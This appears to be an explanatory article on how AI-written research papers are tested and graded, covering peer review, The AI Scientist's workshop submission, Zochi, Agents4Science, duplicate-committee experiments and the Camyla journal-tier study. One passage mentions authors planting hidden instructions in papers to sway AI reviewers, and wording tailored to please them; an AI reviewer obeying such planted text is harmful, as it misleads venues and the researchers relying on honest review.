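# Can AI Write Publishable Research? How AI-Written Papers Are Tested and Graded

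## What counts as publishable work, and how can it be tested?

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can write research papers good enough to publish. These agents are AI models that work through many steps with tools such as a code editor, a web browser and rented computers. Given a broad topic, an agent can choose a question, run experiments, analyze the results and write a paper. Some testers submit these papers to real conferences, while others ask experts or other AI models to grade them. The results depend a good deal on who grades the papers, and also on whether the grader sees only the manuscript (the finished text) or also the artifacts (the code, data and logs that record what the agent did).

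Programs could write papers long before they could do research. In 2005 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released SCIgen, which strings together random sentences, graphs and citations into nonsense computer-science papers. The group wanted to expose conferences with no real standards, and one conference accepted a SCIgen paper without reviewing it. Other people then used the program to pad their publication records, and the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew more than 120 SCIgen papers. Programs that did contribute to research, such as those that worked out chemical structures in the 1970s, each handled one narrow task. In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners released The AI Scientist, one of the first systems to cover the whole process from idea to finished paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues,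 2026) describes how the system proposes ideas, drops those too close to existing literature, runs the experiments, fills in a conference template section by section and reviews the result. A later version wrote a paper that human reviewers scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop.

### From submission to decision

Researchers in most sciences publish in journals, which take submissions all year round. An editor reads each manuscript first and may reject it without consulting anyone else, which is called desk rejection. World Bank researchers compiled figures for several economics journals in 2017 and found desk rejection rates ranging from 21% to 66% of submissions. The editor sends each remaining manuscript to referees, usually one to three researchers from the same field, who write reports and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. The editor then makes the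 decision, and very few papers are accepted without changes.

Most tests of AI-written papers so far come from machine learning, where the most prestigious venues are conferences, above all NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). A conference handles all its papers in one batch on a fixed calendar. For the 2026 meeting, NeurIPS opened reviewing on May 29 and scheduled decisions for September 24.

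NeurIPS uses double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers are anonymous to each other. Authors submit up to nine pages of main text with their names removed. Reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read, and the conference uses those bids to help match papers to reviewers. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a group of papers, reads the reviews and tells the authors in a meta-review what might change the outcome. The authors reply in writing and may report new results, but they may not revise the paper. The reviewers and area chair then discuss the paper, and the area chair decides together with a senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs and tries to keep their standards consistent.

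Peer review chiefly examines the manuscript. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 conference, or roughly four each. Expecting all of them to rerun experiments would be unrealistic, and the conferences do not ask them to. At NeurIPS, authors may submit code and data with the paper, but reviewers need not open them. For theoretical papers, NeurIPS expects reviewers to check the core arguments closely enough to be confident in the results, but not to verify every line.

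Conferences also have rules about AI. NeurIPS does not allow AI models to be authors and holds the human authors responsible for every figure and reference. ICLR requires authors to disclose their use of AI, and in 2026 it desk-rejected every paper that its staff confirmed cited nonexistent publications. Anyone who wants to test a fully AI-written paper at such a venue must therefore arrange this with the organizers or list a human author.

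Reviewers give their opinions partly as numbers. On the 2026 NeurIPS form, they rate quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), and give an overall score from 1 to 6. A 6 is for a technically flawless paper with groundbreaking impact, a 4 is just above the borderline, a 3 is just below it, and a 2 might go to a paper with technical flaws or weak evaluation. Reviewers also rate their confidence from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (they know the related work well and checked the details carefully). Scales differ between venues, so readers need to know the scale to interpret a score. At one ICLR workshop in 2025, a 6 was only a "weak accept".

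Acceptance rates differ even more between venues. ICLR accepted 5,355 of its 19,525 submissions in 2026, or 27.4%. Those submissions include papers that the conference desk-rejected and papers that authors withdrew, often after bad reviews. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, 39% were accepted. The main track of NeurIPS accepted 24.5% in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

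Workshops are small meetings attached to a conference, and each typically has its own organizers and call for papers. They welcome unfinished work and have a lower bar for acceptance than the main conference. Yamada and colleagues give acceptance rates of 70% for one ICLR 2025 workshop and 32% for the main conference that year. Organizers compete to host workshops, and NeurIPS (2026) accepted only 102 of 454 valid proposals, but that rate doesn't measure how hard it is to get a paper into a workshop. Acceptance at a NeurIPS workshop is a very different achievement from acceptance at NeurIPS, though headlines tend to blur the two.

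Journals vary just as widely. American Psychological Association journals rejected between 49% and 90% of submissions in 2016, and researchers in many fields group journals of roughly equal prestige into tiers. Machine learning also has journals, and NeurIPS (2026) invited 88 papers to its 2026 meeting from two of them and from the *Annals of Statistics*. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which supplied 64 of the 88, gives priority to evidence. It asks reviewers to answer yes or no on whether accurate, convincing and clear evidence supports the paper's claims.

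### Four meanings of "publishable"

"Publishable" ordinarily covers at least four properties. A paper is correct if its methods are sound and its claims follow from the evidence. It is new if it adds something that researchers in the field did not know. It is important if the result gives other people reason to use it or change their minds. It is acceptable to a venue if its reviewers and editors would take it. Conference criteria match the first three fairly well. NeurIPS, for example, judges papers on quality, originality and significance, as well as clarity.

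Suppose an agent compares ten standard methods for forecasting rainfall on one small island and finds that the simplest works best. The paper is correct because the agent ran the comparison properly, and new because nobody had made it for that island before. It is hardly important, because few people would do anything differently after reading it. A workshop on simple forecasting methods might accept it, but the main track of NeurIPS almost certainly would not. If the agent had mistakenly tuned the winning method on the same days it used for testing, the finding would be unsupported, but the manuscript could read exactly the same and the workshop might accept it just as readily.

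A paper can also fall short because its result isn't new. NeurIPS gives its reviewers the example of a paper proving that a linear classifier, which separates two groups of data with a straight line, cannot follow a curved boundary. The proof would be rigorous, clear and significant, but readers would already know the result or not be surprised by it.

Unlike the other three properties, acceptability depends on the venue as well as the paper. NeurIPS requires negative results (reports that something does not work) to meet a high standard of significance and originality, while the ICLR workshop with the 70% acceptance rate exists partly to collect them. The same paper could therefore fail at NeurIPS and succeed at the workshop without either set of reviewers making a mistake.

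### Reliability, validity and proxies

Using these judgments to measure AI systems requires two more concepts, reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated gradings of the same paper agree. Validity is how well a score measures what it is supposed to measure. A grader who marked papers only by length would give the same paper the same mark every time, so the marks would be perfectly reliable but have almost no validity as a measure of research quality.

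Peer review is only partly reliable. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Both figures can be true because most of the agreement comes from papers that both committees rejected. For example, if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they agree on only 12 of those, each accepts 13 that the other rejects, which makes 26 disagreements.

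Low reliability also limits validity, because a decision that depends on which committee reviews the paper cannot closely track any fixed property of the paper. Averaging over many papers helps, but tests of AI systems have often included only a few.

Acceptance is also a proxy for a paper's quality, which nobody can observe directly. A paper's importance may take years to become clear, whereas a decision letter arrives within months. A grader's guess about which journal would publish a paper is a less direct proxy, because it predicts an editor's decision, which is itself a proxy for quality.

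### Fixed metrics and whole papers

Some tests avoid these difficulties by scoring agents on a fixed metric instead of grading papers. The testers decide what counts as success before the agent starts. RE-Bench, an early example, gives agents and human experts seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, with time limits, and scores their work automatically. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has agents reproduce the results of 20 published machine-learning papers from scratch and grades each attempt against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

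Such tests are objective, repeatable and cheap to run at scale, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. But they object that much of research happens before anyone has a metric. A researcher must choose which hypotheses deserve attention, decide what evidence would settle the question and notice when an approach has failed. An agent could do very well on RE-Bench without being able to tell what is worth studying. Testing that ability requires the agent to write a whole paper, which a person or a machine must then judge.

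The judge is increasingly another AI model. An AI judge compares papers or marks them against a rubric, while an AI reviewer writes a review, gives a score, or does both. Setting one up mostly means writing a prompt that includes a role ("you are reviewing for a machine-learning conference"), the criteria, a description of each score on the scale, the text of the paper, and the answer format. For a comparison, the tester gives the model two papers and asks it to pick the better one. A careful tester repeats the comparison with the order reversed, in case the model favors whichever paper comes first.

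The reviewer that Yamada and colleagues built for The AI Scientist follows the NeurIPS review guidelines. It scores a paper's soundness, presentation, contribution and overall merit, gives a confidence score, lists strengths and weaknesses, and decides whether to accept or reject. Because a single run can be erratic, the system produces five reviews. The model then acts as an area chair and makes a final decision based on all five. This should improve reliability, but it improves validity much less, since five runs of one model are likely to share blind spots.

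Another problem with AI judges is that authors can write to please them. NeurIPS forbids prompt injection, in which an author plants instructions in a paper to sway an AI reviewer, but it concedes that merely adjusting the wording to please one is a gray area. Human review is no longer free of AI either, so a tester who sends an AI-written paper to a conference for a human opinion may not get one. For its 2026 conference, ICLR ran two AI-text detectors over every review and told area chairs which ones both detectors had flagged as entirely machine-written.

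The table lists the main designs for grading whole papers. The last design is the rarest. One version of it is the shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the research question from an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result.

| Design | Who grades | What the grader sees | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live peer review | The venue's reviewers and chairs or editors | The manuscript, sometimes with code | Scores and a decision | Decisions vary between committees; testers may keep quiet about rejected papers |
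| Tier scoring | Experts or an AI judge | Usually the manuscript | The journal tier that the paper seems to fit | A guess at a decision no editor has made |
| Head-to-head comparison | Experts or an AI judge | An AI-written paper beside a published one | A preference, or a share of wins | The result depends on which published papers the tester picks |
| AI review | An AI reviewer | Usually the manuscript | A written review, scores or both | Shared blind spots across runs; authors can tailor text to the model |
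| Grading with artifacts | Experts or an AI judge | The manuscript with its code, data and logs | Scores and a check of claims against the record | Slow, and only as good as the records |
| Grading by the scientist who set the question | A researcher who has worked on the same question | The agent's paper, sometimes with artifacts | A detailed expert review | The grader usually knows that an AI wrote it and may prefer their own approach; few papers per study |

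## What does it show when reviewers accept an AI-written paper?

Only a few developers have openly submitted AI-written papers to real venues. In the best-documented case, workshop reviewers gave one of three such papers scores high enough for acceptance. The strength of this evidence depends on how many papers the developers discarded before submitting, how much people contributed, and how often the venue accepts weak papers.

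### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

In early 2025 Sakana AI and its academic partners submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which looks for negative results and explanations of why deep learning fails in practice. The workshop's organizers and ICLR's leaders agreed to the test in advance. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Scientist-v2* that the workshop received 43 papers in all, and that reviewers knew some might be AI-written but not which ones, and could opt out of judging AI-written papers. This was a reasonably good blind test, although the reviewers most hostile to such papers may have opted out.

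The three papers came from a much larger output. Yamada and colleagues reported in 2026 that the system proposed 161 ideas, from which the team chose three. (The 2025 report put the number of ideas at about 40.) The system then made 30 attempts at the experiments and wrote 37 manuscripts. The team submitted one manuscript for each idea. The paper that succeeded was one of 24 write-ups of the same idea.

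To choose which manuscripts to submit, the team checked whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and really tested the idea, and whether the draft had faults such as broken citations or duplicated figures. Nobody edited the code, the results or the text. Yamada and colleagues compare their role to a professor's in deciding which students' work is ready to send out. They also argue that the filtering only saved resources, since the system would have written the same three papers without it. The papers would have been the same, but if the team had submitted all 37 manuscripts, reviewers would probably have accepted a smaller share than one in three, because the team had held back the drafts it thought weaker. The team says it wanted to find out whether at least one paper could pass review, and left the success rate for later work.

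The successful paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 placed it in roughly the top 45% of submissions, while the other two papers scored too low for acceptance. The workshop never formally accepted the successful paper, because the team had promised to withdraw any paper that succeeded and the organizers therefore skipped the meta-review. Sakana AI concedes in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organizers could still have rejected the paper at that stage. The organizers told the team that they would very likely have accepted it.

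The paper reported the AI Scientist's attempt to make a neural network better at handling new combinations of familiar parts by penalizing large changes in its representations from one step of the input to the next. This did not help. The reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result, but they wanted tests on more kinds of network and a better reason to expect the method to work. Two of them let the team publish their reviews. One gave the 7 and was fairly confident. The other gave a 6 with a confidence of 2, which on that form means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper. Neither review mentions that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data, which the team found when it read the code.

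At the workshop's 70% acceptance rate, three papers would get about two acceptances on average, and one or none about 22% of the time. One acceptance in three is slightly below the workshop's average, but chance could easily explain the difference. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* quotes Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who thought a mediocre graduate student could do as well. The team reviewed all three papers and concluded that none met the standard of the main ICLR conference.

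### Zochi and Agents4Science

A second system reached a much more selective venue, with more human help. Intology announced in *zochi publishes a paper* that its system Zochi had written a paper accepted to the main conference of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. ACL (2025) counted more than 8,300 submissions and 1,700 acceptances to the main conference, a rate of about 20%. Intology reports a meta-review score of 4, which it says put the paper in the top 8.2% of submissions. This acceptance is far stronger evidence of the paper's quality than a workshop acceptance.

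The paper's acceptance is weaker evidence of what Zochi can do alone. According to Intology, people supplied only a broad topic in AI safety, and the system chose the question, designed the method, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People then made the figures, formatted citations and fixed small errors. They also checked all the results and code before submission and wrote the reply to the reviewers. The checks and the reply matter a good deal, because a code check exposed the overlapping data in Sakana's paper and a reply can change a decision. An ICLR workshop had also accepted an earlier version, so reviewers' comments may have helped shape the later one.

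Intology submitted only this paper to ACL, but did not disclose how many others Zochi had written. Intology's announcement also did not mention whether ACL's reviewers knew that an AI system had done most of the work. The company's researchers were the named authors, and it recommends crediting AI systems in the acknowledgments instead.

Some acceptances mean very little. A third developer, Autoscience, submitted papers by its system Carl to the Tiny Papers track at ICLR 2025, which has a lower standard for acceptance than an ordinary workshop. Yamada and colleagues, who built a rival system, point out that people wrote the related-work section and edited several other sections, and that the reviewers on average recommended rejection. The track, which aims to be inclusive, still accepted papers.

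The organizers of Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, openly required every paper to have an AI system as its main author and allowed people as co-authors. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three AI reviewers scored each complete paper from 1 to 6. Only the 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went on to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organizers then accepted 48 papers, or 19% of the complete submissions.

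An acceptance rate depends on the competition as well as the standard, so the similar rates at Agents4Science and ACL don't show that the two were equally strict. At ACL, Zochi's paper competed with thousands of papers from ordinary research groups. At Agents4Science, every rival paper was also mainly the work of AI, and 174 of them received no review from a human expert. The AI reviewers that rejected those papers differed widely in severity, with average scores from 2.30 for GPT-5 to 4.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

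The figures on human help are more useful. Authors had to state how much AI had contributed to each of four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the manuscript. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Those shares imply that the organizers accepted about 12% of the fully AI-driven papers and about 21% of the others. (They also imply that seven of the 48 accepted papers were fully AI-driven, but *The Denario project* (2025), a report on a system that wrote one of them, counts only five.) Bianchi and colleagues take the gap as a sign that better work tended to involve people more. They may be right, but the authors estimated AI's contribution themselves, and researchers who put more time into a project may also have started with better questions.

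The organizers also ran an automated search for every reference in every paper. The search failed to find one or more references in 56% of the complete submissions, which suggests that an AI system had invented them and the human co-authors had not checked.

### Rules and undeclared papers in 2026

In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues listed notable tests of AI systems on research. Only two of them, the tests of The AI Scientist and Zochi, relied on blind peer review. Both date from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the much stronger models of late 2026 could get past reviewers.

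Conference rules may help explain the gap. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers. NeurIPS required papers in its 2026 position-paper track, which is for arguments rather than new results, to be substantially the work of humans. ACL asks authors to say where they used automatically generated text about existing ideas, and its policy deals separately with new ideas from a model that would have earned a human colleague co-authorship or thanks. Developers who want to test a fully automated system without breaking such rules must use workshops or special events, or negotiate an exemption. Others could ignore the rules and may not be caught, since Sui says venues usually lack reliable ways to detect AI-written work.

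Many authors seem to ignore them. According to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, the detector Pangram gave its maximum AI score to 273 of the 971 papers in that NeurIPS track. Such figures are shaky, because the share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7% when NeurIPS changed one setting.

Invented references provide firmer evidence. ACL (2026) found citations to nonexistent literature in more than 100 papers that it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. A program flagged suspicious references, and senior organizers confirmed by hand that the works did not exist. Reviewers had caught many other cases earlier. These cases show that reviewers at a selective conference can accept a paper without looking up its sources. However, they don't prove that AI wrote the papers, and nobody knows how much of the research AI did, so the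 papers cannot serve as tests of any AI system.

### Two committees, one set of papers

The two NeurIPS experiments with duplicate committees measured how much a decision depends on who makes it. For the 2014 conference, program chairs Cortes and Lawrence sent 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). They divided the reviewers at random and the area chairs by hand, so that both committees had the expertise they needed. Authors replied to each committee separately, and the conference accepted any paper that either committee wanted to accept.

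Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, ran a variant in 2021 with a random 10% of submissions. They told the affected authors shortly before the reviews came out, and asked them to answer the two sets of reviews independently and keep the experiment confidential. Yamada and colleagues, who used the 2021 results as a yardstick for their own AI reviewer, give the counts without the withdrawn papers:

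| | Committee B accepted | Committee B rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepted | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| Committee A rejected | 96 | 462 | 558 |
| Total | 195 | 569 | 764 |

The committees disagreed on 203 of the 764 papers, or 27%, about the same share as in 2014. Committee B rejected 52% of the papers that committee A accepted, and committee A rejected 49% of those that committee B accepted. If committee B had chosen the 195 papers it accepted at random, it would have rejected about 74% of the papers that committee A accepted. The reviewers clearly did better than chance, but chance still had a large effect on which papers were accepted.

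Committee B accepted 96 of the 558 papers that committee A rejected, or 17%. Some of those were presumably good papers that committee A had misjudged, so this isn't the acceptance rate for bad papers. Still, a paper rejected once has a fair chance with other reviewers, and its eventual acceptance doesn't reveal the earlier rejection.

Yamada and colleagues call the 2021 experiment the only modern one of its kind. Submissions have grown a lot since then, and Kirgis and colleagues expect AI-written papers and reviews to add to the existing problems of peer review. Both experiments covered only the main conference. Reviewing at workshops, where most of the AI-written papers have been submitted, could be more or less consistent.

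### Counting the failures

Luck matters more when a developer can produce many papers cheaply. Jeff Clune, a member of the AI Scientist team, gave Scientific American an estimate of around $140 per paper, and the system took at most 15 hours to produce one. Kirgis and colleagues warn that a developer could submit many such papers, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections.

Suppose a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance (an invented figure) and a developer submits ten of them. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, at a cost of about $1,400 by Clune's estimate. With 22 papers, the chance rises to about 90%. The chance is lower if the papers share a flaw that reviewers easily spot, because the decisions are then no longer independent.

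If a developer submitted several AI-written papers and announced only the one that was accepted, readers of the announcement could not tell that there had been others. Sakana's test avoids this problem because the organizers knew about the experiment and agreed on three papers beforehand. For Zochi, readers have to rely on Intology's statement that it submitted only one paper.

Disclosing every submission does not settle the matter either, because an accepted paper may still be a weak one. As a second illustration, suppose that 10% of a system's papers are good, and that reviewers accept 60% of good papers and 15% of weak ones. Out of 1,000 papers, they accept 60 of the 100 good ones and 135 of the 900 weak ones. The probability that an accepted paper is good is then

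0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.06 / 0.195 ≈ 31%.

These imaginary reviewers are four times as likely to accept a good paper as a weak one, and they accept 19.5% of papers overall, a rate similar to a leading conference's. Their approval triples the probability that a paper is good, from 10% to 31%, but most accepted papers are still weak because so many of the submissions are. If half of the submissions had been good, 80% of the papers accepted by the same reviewers would have been good. Acceptance is therefore weaker evidence for a system that produces mostly poor work than for a research group with a strong record, even at the same venue. A second acceptance from an independent committee would raise the probability that a paper is good from 31% to 64%.

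Sakana's team read its manuscripts and discarded 34 of 37, which presumably raised the share of good papers among those it submitted. The reviewers' approval of a paper is therefore more likely to be right, but it is weaker evidence of the system's ability, because people helped by choosing which papers to submit.

### What live review offers, and what it costs

Despite these faults, live review has strengths that are hard to get elsewhere. Reviewers who don't know which papers are AI-written can't favor or punish them for it, whereas the experts who grade an agent's work in a shadow evaluation usually know. The reviewers also have no stake in the developer's success. They judge the paper beside human work submitted to the same venue in the same month, so they hold it to a standard that researchers have to meet.

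However, some reviewers break the rules on using AI. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran its 2026 review under two policies. One banned AI models altogether, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that 398 reviewers broke the rules they had agreed to. These reviewers had to review because they had submitted papers themselves, and the conference desk-rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions.

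Live tests also take up volunteers' time. Sakana kept its test to three papers partly to avoid overburdening the workshop's reviewers. Undeclared submissions have no such limit, and somebody has to screen them. Reiter (2026), an editor at a language-technology journal, writes in *desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* that editors there check every suspected AI-written paper by hand, because he considers it bad practice to reject one on a detector's score alone.

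The preprint server arXiv lets researchers post papers before or without peer review. In May 2026, the head of its computer-science section announced a one-year ban for authors who leave clear evidence of unchecked AI output in a paper, 机器之心 reports. After the ban, those authors must get each paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue before they can post it, which shifts some of the checking back to volunteer reviewers.

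TMLR has also had a surge in submissions. 机器之心 reports that they tripled in a year and that single-author submissions grew thirteenfold. TMLR's editors desk-rejected about 6% of papers in 2023 and about 53% in 2026. In July 2026 they introduced annual quotas, which allow two papers to someone who always writes alone and more to people who share authorship. Active reviewers get double their usual quota. In August the editors added a new test to TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, which is whether a paper communicates its findings clearly to its intended audience. They warned that a paper written almost entirely by current AI systems would probably fail it.

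That same month Nihar Shah, one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, tried asking authors about their own papers. He picked ten submissions that were heading for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk before any review. One withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one agreed to a meeting but did not turn up. Shah held meetings about the other seven papers. He began with basic questions, such as what a symbol stood for or where the paper supported a claim in its abstract, and went on to technical details.

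Only one author answered every question. Three could explain the general idea but struggled with the details, and three could not answer even the basic questions. Two of the authors who failed the basic questions later sent written answers, which Pangram rated as entirely AI-written. Even the author who answered every question had made a serious error in a main result, and admitted it when Shah pointed it out. TMLR rejected all ten papers and invited only that author to resubmit.

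Shah chose the small sample informally from papers that already looked bad, so it can't show how common such authors are. A reviewer with only a few hours relies on the author to have checked the details and to be able to explain and correct them if asked. Some of these authors could not have done that. If their papers had got past the editors and been accepted, the reviewers might have been the first people to read and understand them.

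Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on eight of the papers, even with an AI model helping him read them. At that rate no journal could interview all its authors. He and his colleagues have since tested an automated version, which writes questions about a paper and has the author answer them under supervision. In a trial, 31 researchers each answered questions about one of their own papers and one unfamiliar paper. The scores separated the two fairly well, but even at its most accurate setting the system misclassified about 20% of sessions, so a journal that relied on it might turn away one genuine author in five.

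## How are AI-written papers scored against journal tiers?

Testers who don't want to burden a venue's volunteers can compare AI-written papers with papers that journals have already published. Graders score both sets on the same scale without knowing which is which, and the testers then work out which tier's papers the AI-written ones most resemble. A large test of this kind was part of the evaluation of Camyla, a system that does research on medical image segmentation, which means marking out an organ or a tumor on a scan pixel by pixel. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Camyla* that senior reviewers scored the system's papers at the boundary between the top two of three journal tiers, but the results from other graders in the same test were quite different.

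### Forty papers from 62 attempts

Camyla starts with a set of scans on which experts have marked the correct outlines. It searches the literature for unsolved problems, proposes a new neural-network design, writes the code, trains the network and revises it, usually with a limit of 30 trials. The team tested it on 31 datasets that the journal *Scientific Data* published in 2025, so that the AI models inside Camyla were less likely to have memorized good solutions. The team used five of the datasets to develop the system and held back the other 26 as a blind test. Camyla ran on all 31 datasets twice, once with DeepSeek V3.2 proposing the ideas and once with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

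For each dataset, the team also trained up to 14 established network designs and took the best one as the baseline. Camyla succeeded if its outlines overlapped with the experts' outlines by at least half a percentage point more than the baseline's did, or if the overlap was about the same but the boundary error was smaller. It met this standard in 18 attempts with DeepSeek and 22 with Claude, and wrote a manuscript for each. The other 22 attempts produced no manuscript. Fees for the AI models averaged about $25 per dataset, and the computing took roughly 28 days on a cluster of eight graphics processors.

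Gao and colleagues did not submit the papers anywhere because they thought this would break the venues' policies and waste reviewers' time. Instead, they collected 90 papers on the same subject, all from 2025, with five from each of 18 journals. Tier 1 was the two most prestigious journals, *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging* and *Medical Image Analysis*. Tier 2 had seven specialist journals from the top quarter of the Journal Citation Reports rankings, and tier 3 had nine other journals in the field. Gao and colleagues note that the developers of a similar system, the Medical AI Scientist, compared only five AI-written papers with 15 published ones, all on a single task.

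The team then converted all 130 papers into summary cards. Each card gave the title, the problem, the claimed contributions, an overview of the method, the main experimental findings and the conclusions. Fifteen people, five senior and ten junior, each reviewed 30 cards, for a total of 450 reviews. They scored each paper from 0 to 5 on the clarity of the problem, the novelty of the method, the completeness of the experiments and their overall recommendation. Five AI models scored the same cards, and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system, scored the complete manuscripts.

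### Between tier 1 and tier 2

Different graders use a scale differently, so their raw scores are hard to compare. A simple remedy is to measure where the AI-written papers fall between each grader's own average for tier 2 (0%) and for tier 1 (100%). For the senior reviewers, the calculation is

(3.311 − 3.217) / (3.364 − 3.217) = 0.094 / 0.147 ≈ 64%.

The table gives the average overall scores that Gao and colleagues report, along with this position calculated for each group. A negative figure means the AI-written papers scored below the tier 2 average.

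| Grader | Material | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | AI-written | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 senior reviewers | Cards | 3.364 | 3.217 | 2.792 | 3.311 | 64% |
| 10 junior reviewers | Cards | 3.208 | 3.109 | 2.433 | 3.053 | −57% |
| All 15 reviewers | Cards | 3.257 | 3.145 | 2.558 | 3.137 | −7% |
| 5 AI models | Cards | 3.644 | 3.051 | 2.492 | 3.610 | 94% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer, 32 blind-test papers | Full papers | 5.690 | 4.603 | 4.422 | 4.766 | 15% |
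| Stanford Agentic Reviewer, all 40 papers | Full papers | 5.690 | 4.603 | 4.422 | 4.685 | 8% |

The headline claim is accurate for the five senior reviewers. Across all 15 reviewers, however, the AI-written papers scored 0.008 points below the tier 2 average, which suggests that they were typical tier 2 papers. That would still be a good result for a system that works without human help, though less impressive than reaching the edge of the top tier.

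The firmest result from the human reviews is that both senior and junior reviewers scored the AI-written papers well above tier 3, by 0.52 and 0.62 points respectively. Gao and colleagues describe the junior reviewers' scores as showing a similar pattern to the seniors', although the juniors put the AI-written papers below tier 2. The seniors presumably know the journals better, which is a reason to trust them more, but the juniors wrote twice as many reviews and separated tier 2 from tier 3 more clearly.

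The position between tiers 1 and 2 is much less certain, because the seniors' averages for those tiers differ by only 0.147 points on a five-point scale. The five seniors wrote 150 reviews of 130 papers, just over one per paper. If they spread their reviews evenly, the ten tier 1 papers received about 12 senior reviews in total. If one of those reviews had been a point lower, the tier 1 average would have dropped to about 3.28, below the average for the AI-written papers. If it had been a point higher, the AI-written papers' position between the two tiers would have fallen from 64% to about 40%. The paper also labels the human scores as provisional.

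The AI models separated the top two tiers by 0.593 points, about four times as much as the senior reviewers did, so a few odd scores would matter less. But their 94% result may be biased, because AI models might well prefer ideas that resemble their own. One of the five graders, DeepSeek V3.2, had proposed the ideas behind 18 of the 40 papers, and another, Claude Opus 4.6, belongs to the same family as the model that proposed the rest. The human reviewers who read the same cards were less impressed.

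The Stanford Agentic Reviewer separated tier 1 from tier 2 by more than a full point and placed the blind-test papers much closer to tier 2. But it barely distinguished tier 2 from tier 3, so its scores can't show whether the AI-written papers are better than ordinary tier 3 work. The eight papers from the development datasets averaged 4.363, below even the tier 3 average. Gao and colleagues say they expected these papers to do worse, although developers usually tune a system to do well on the data they build it with. With only eight papers, the difference could easily be chance.

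### What the cards and the selection leave out

The cards listed no authors and removed differences in formatting, so reviewers could not recognize a journal's layout. They also let each reviewer cover 30 papers. But a card presents a paper's claims without most of the evidence for them. Someone who reads that a new network beat the baseline can't inspect the tables, follow the equations or see how many scans were in the test. Reviewers still had to score the completeness of the experiments, the criterion on which Camyla's papers matched tier 1 most consistently. Camyla routinely retrains its network with one component removed at a time, and a list of such tests looks thorough on a card.

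The Stanford Agentic Reviewer gave a position of 15%, while the AI models gave 94%. This may be partly because the reviewer read full papers and the models read cards. But the graders were also different, so the results don't show how much the cards mattered. Having the same graders score both the cards and the full papers would have been a cleaner test.

The system also looks better because only successful attempts yield a manuscript. The scores cover the best 40 of 62 attempts, so a user can infer little from them about results on a new dataset. The comparison is still reasonably fair for finished papers, because journals mostly publish successes too. But many of Camyla's successes were slight. In 13 of the 40, the overlap with the experts' outlines was no more than half a point better than the baseline's, and the system won on boundary error alone. In 12 of the 40 (30%), the team's own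 statistical tests found no significant improvement on either measure.

A long search also makes lucky results more likely. On one set of eye images, Camyla raised the overlap from 71% to 82% over 33 trials. The final comparison used only eight images, and the improvement was not statistically significant. A summary card could describe the gain as large without misquoting any number.

The test also can't show where each journal's threshold for acceptance lies, because all 90 comparison papers had been accepted. The threshold is lower than the average score of a journal's published papers, since many accepted papers fall below that average. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how close the AI-written papers came to a tier rather than whether a journal would accept them, and that their graders may have missed problems with novelty or clinical relevance.

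### Where a paper should appear, and where it will

Camyla's reviewers scored the papers, and the team inferred the tier from the scores. The Unjournal, an organization that pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science, asks its evaluators about tiers directly. It publishes their reports and ratings but doesn't accept or reject papers. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) describes its two tier scales, which both run from 0 (unpublishable) to 5 (one of the top five economics journals) and allow values in between. Evaluators use one scale to say where the paper should be published and the other to predict where it will be. For each answer, they also give a 90% credible interval, the range they think has a 90% chance of containing the right value.

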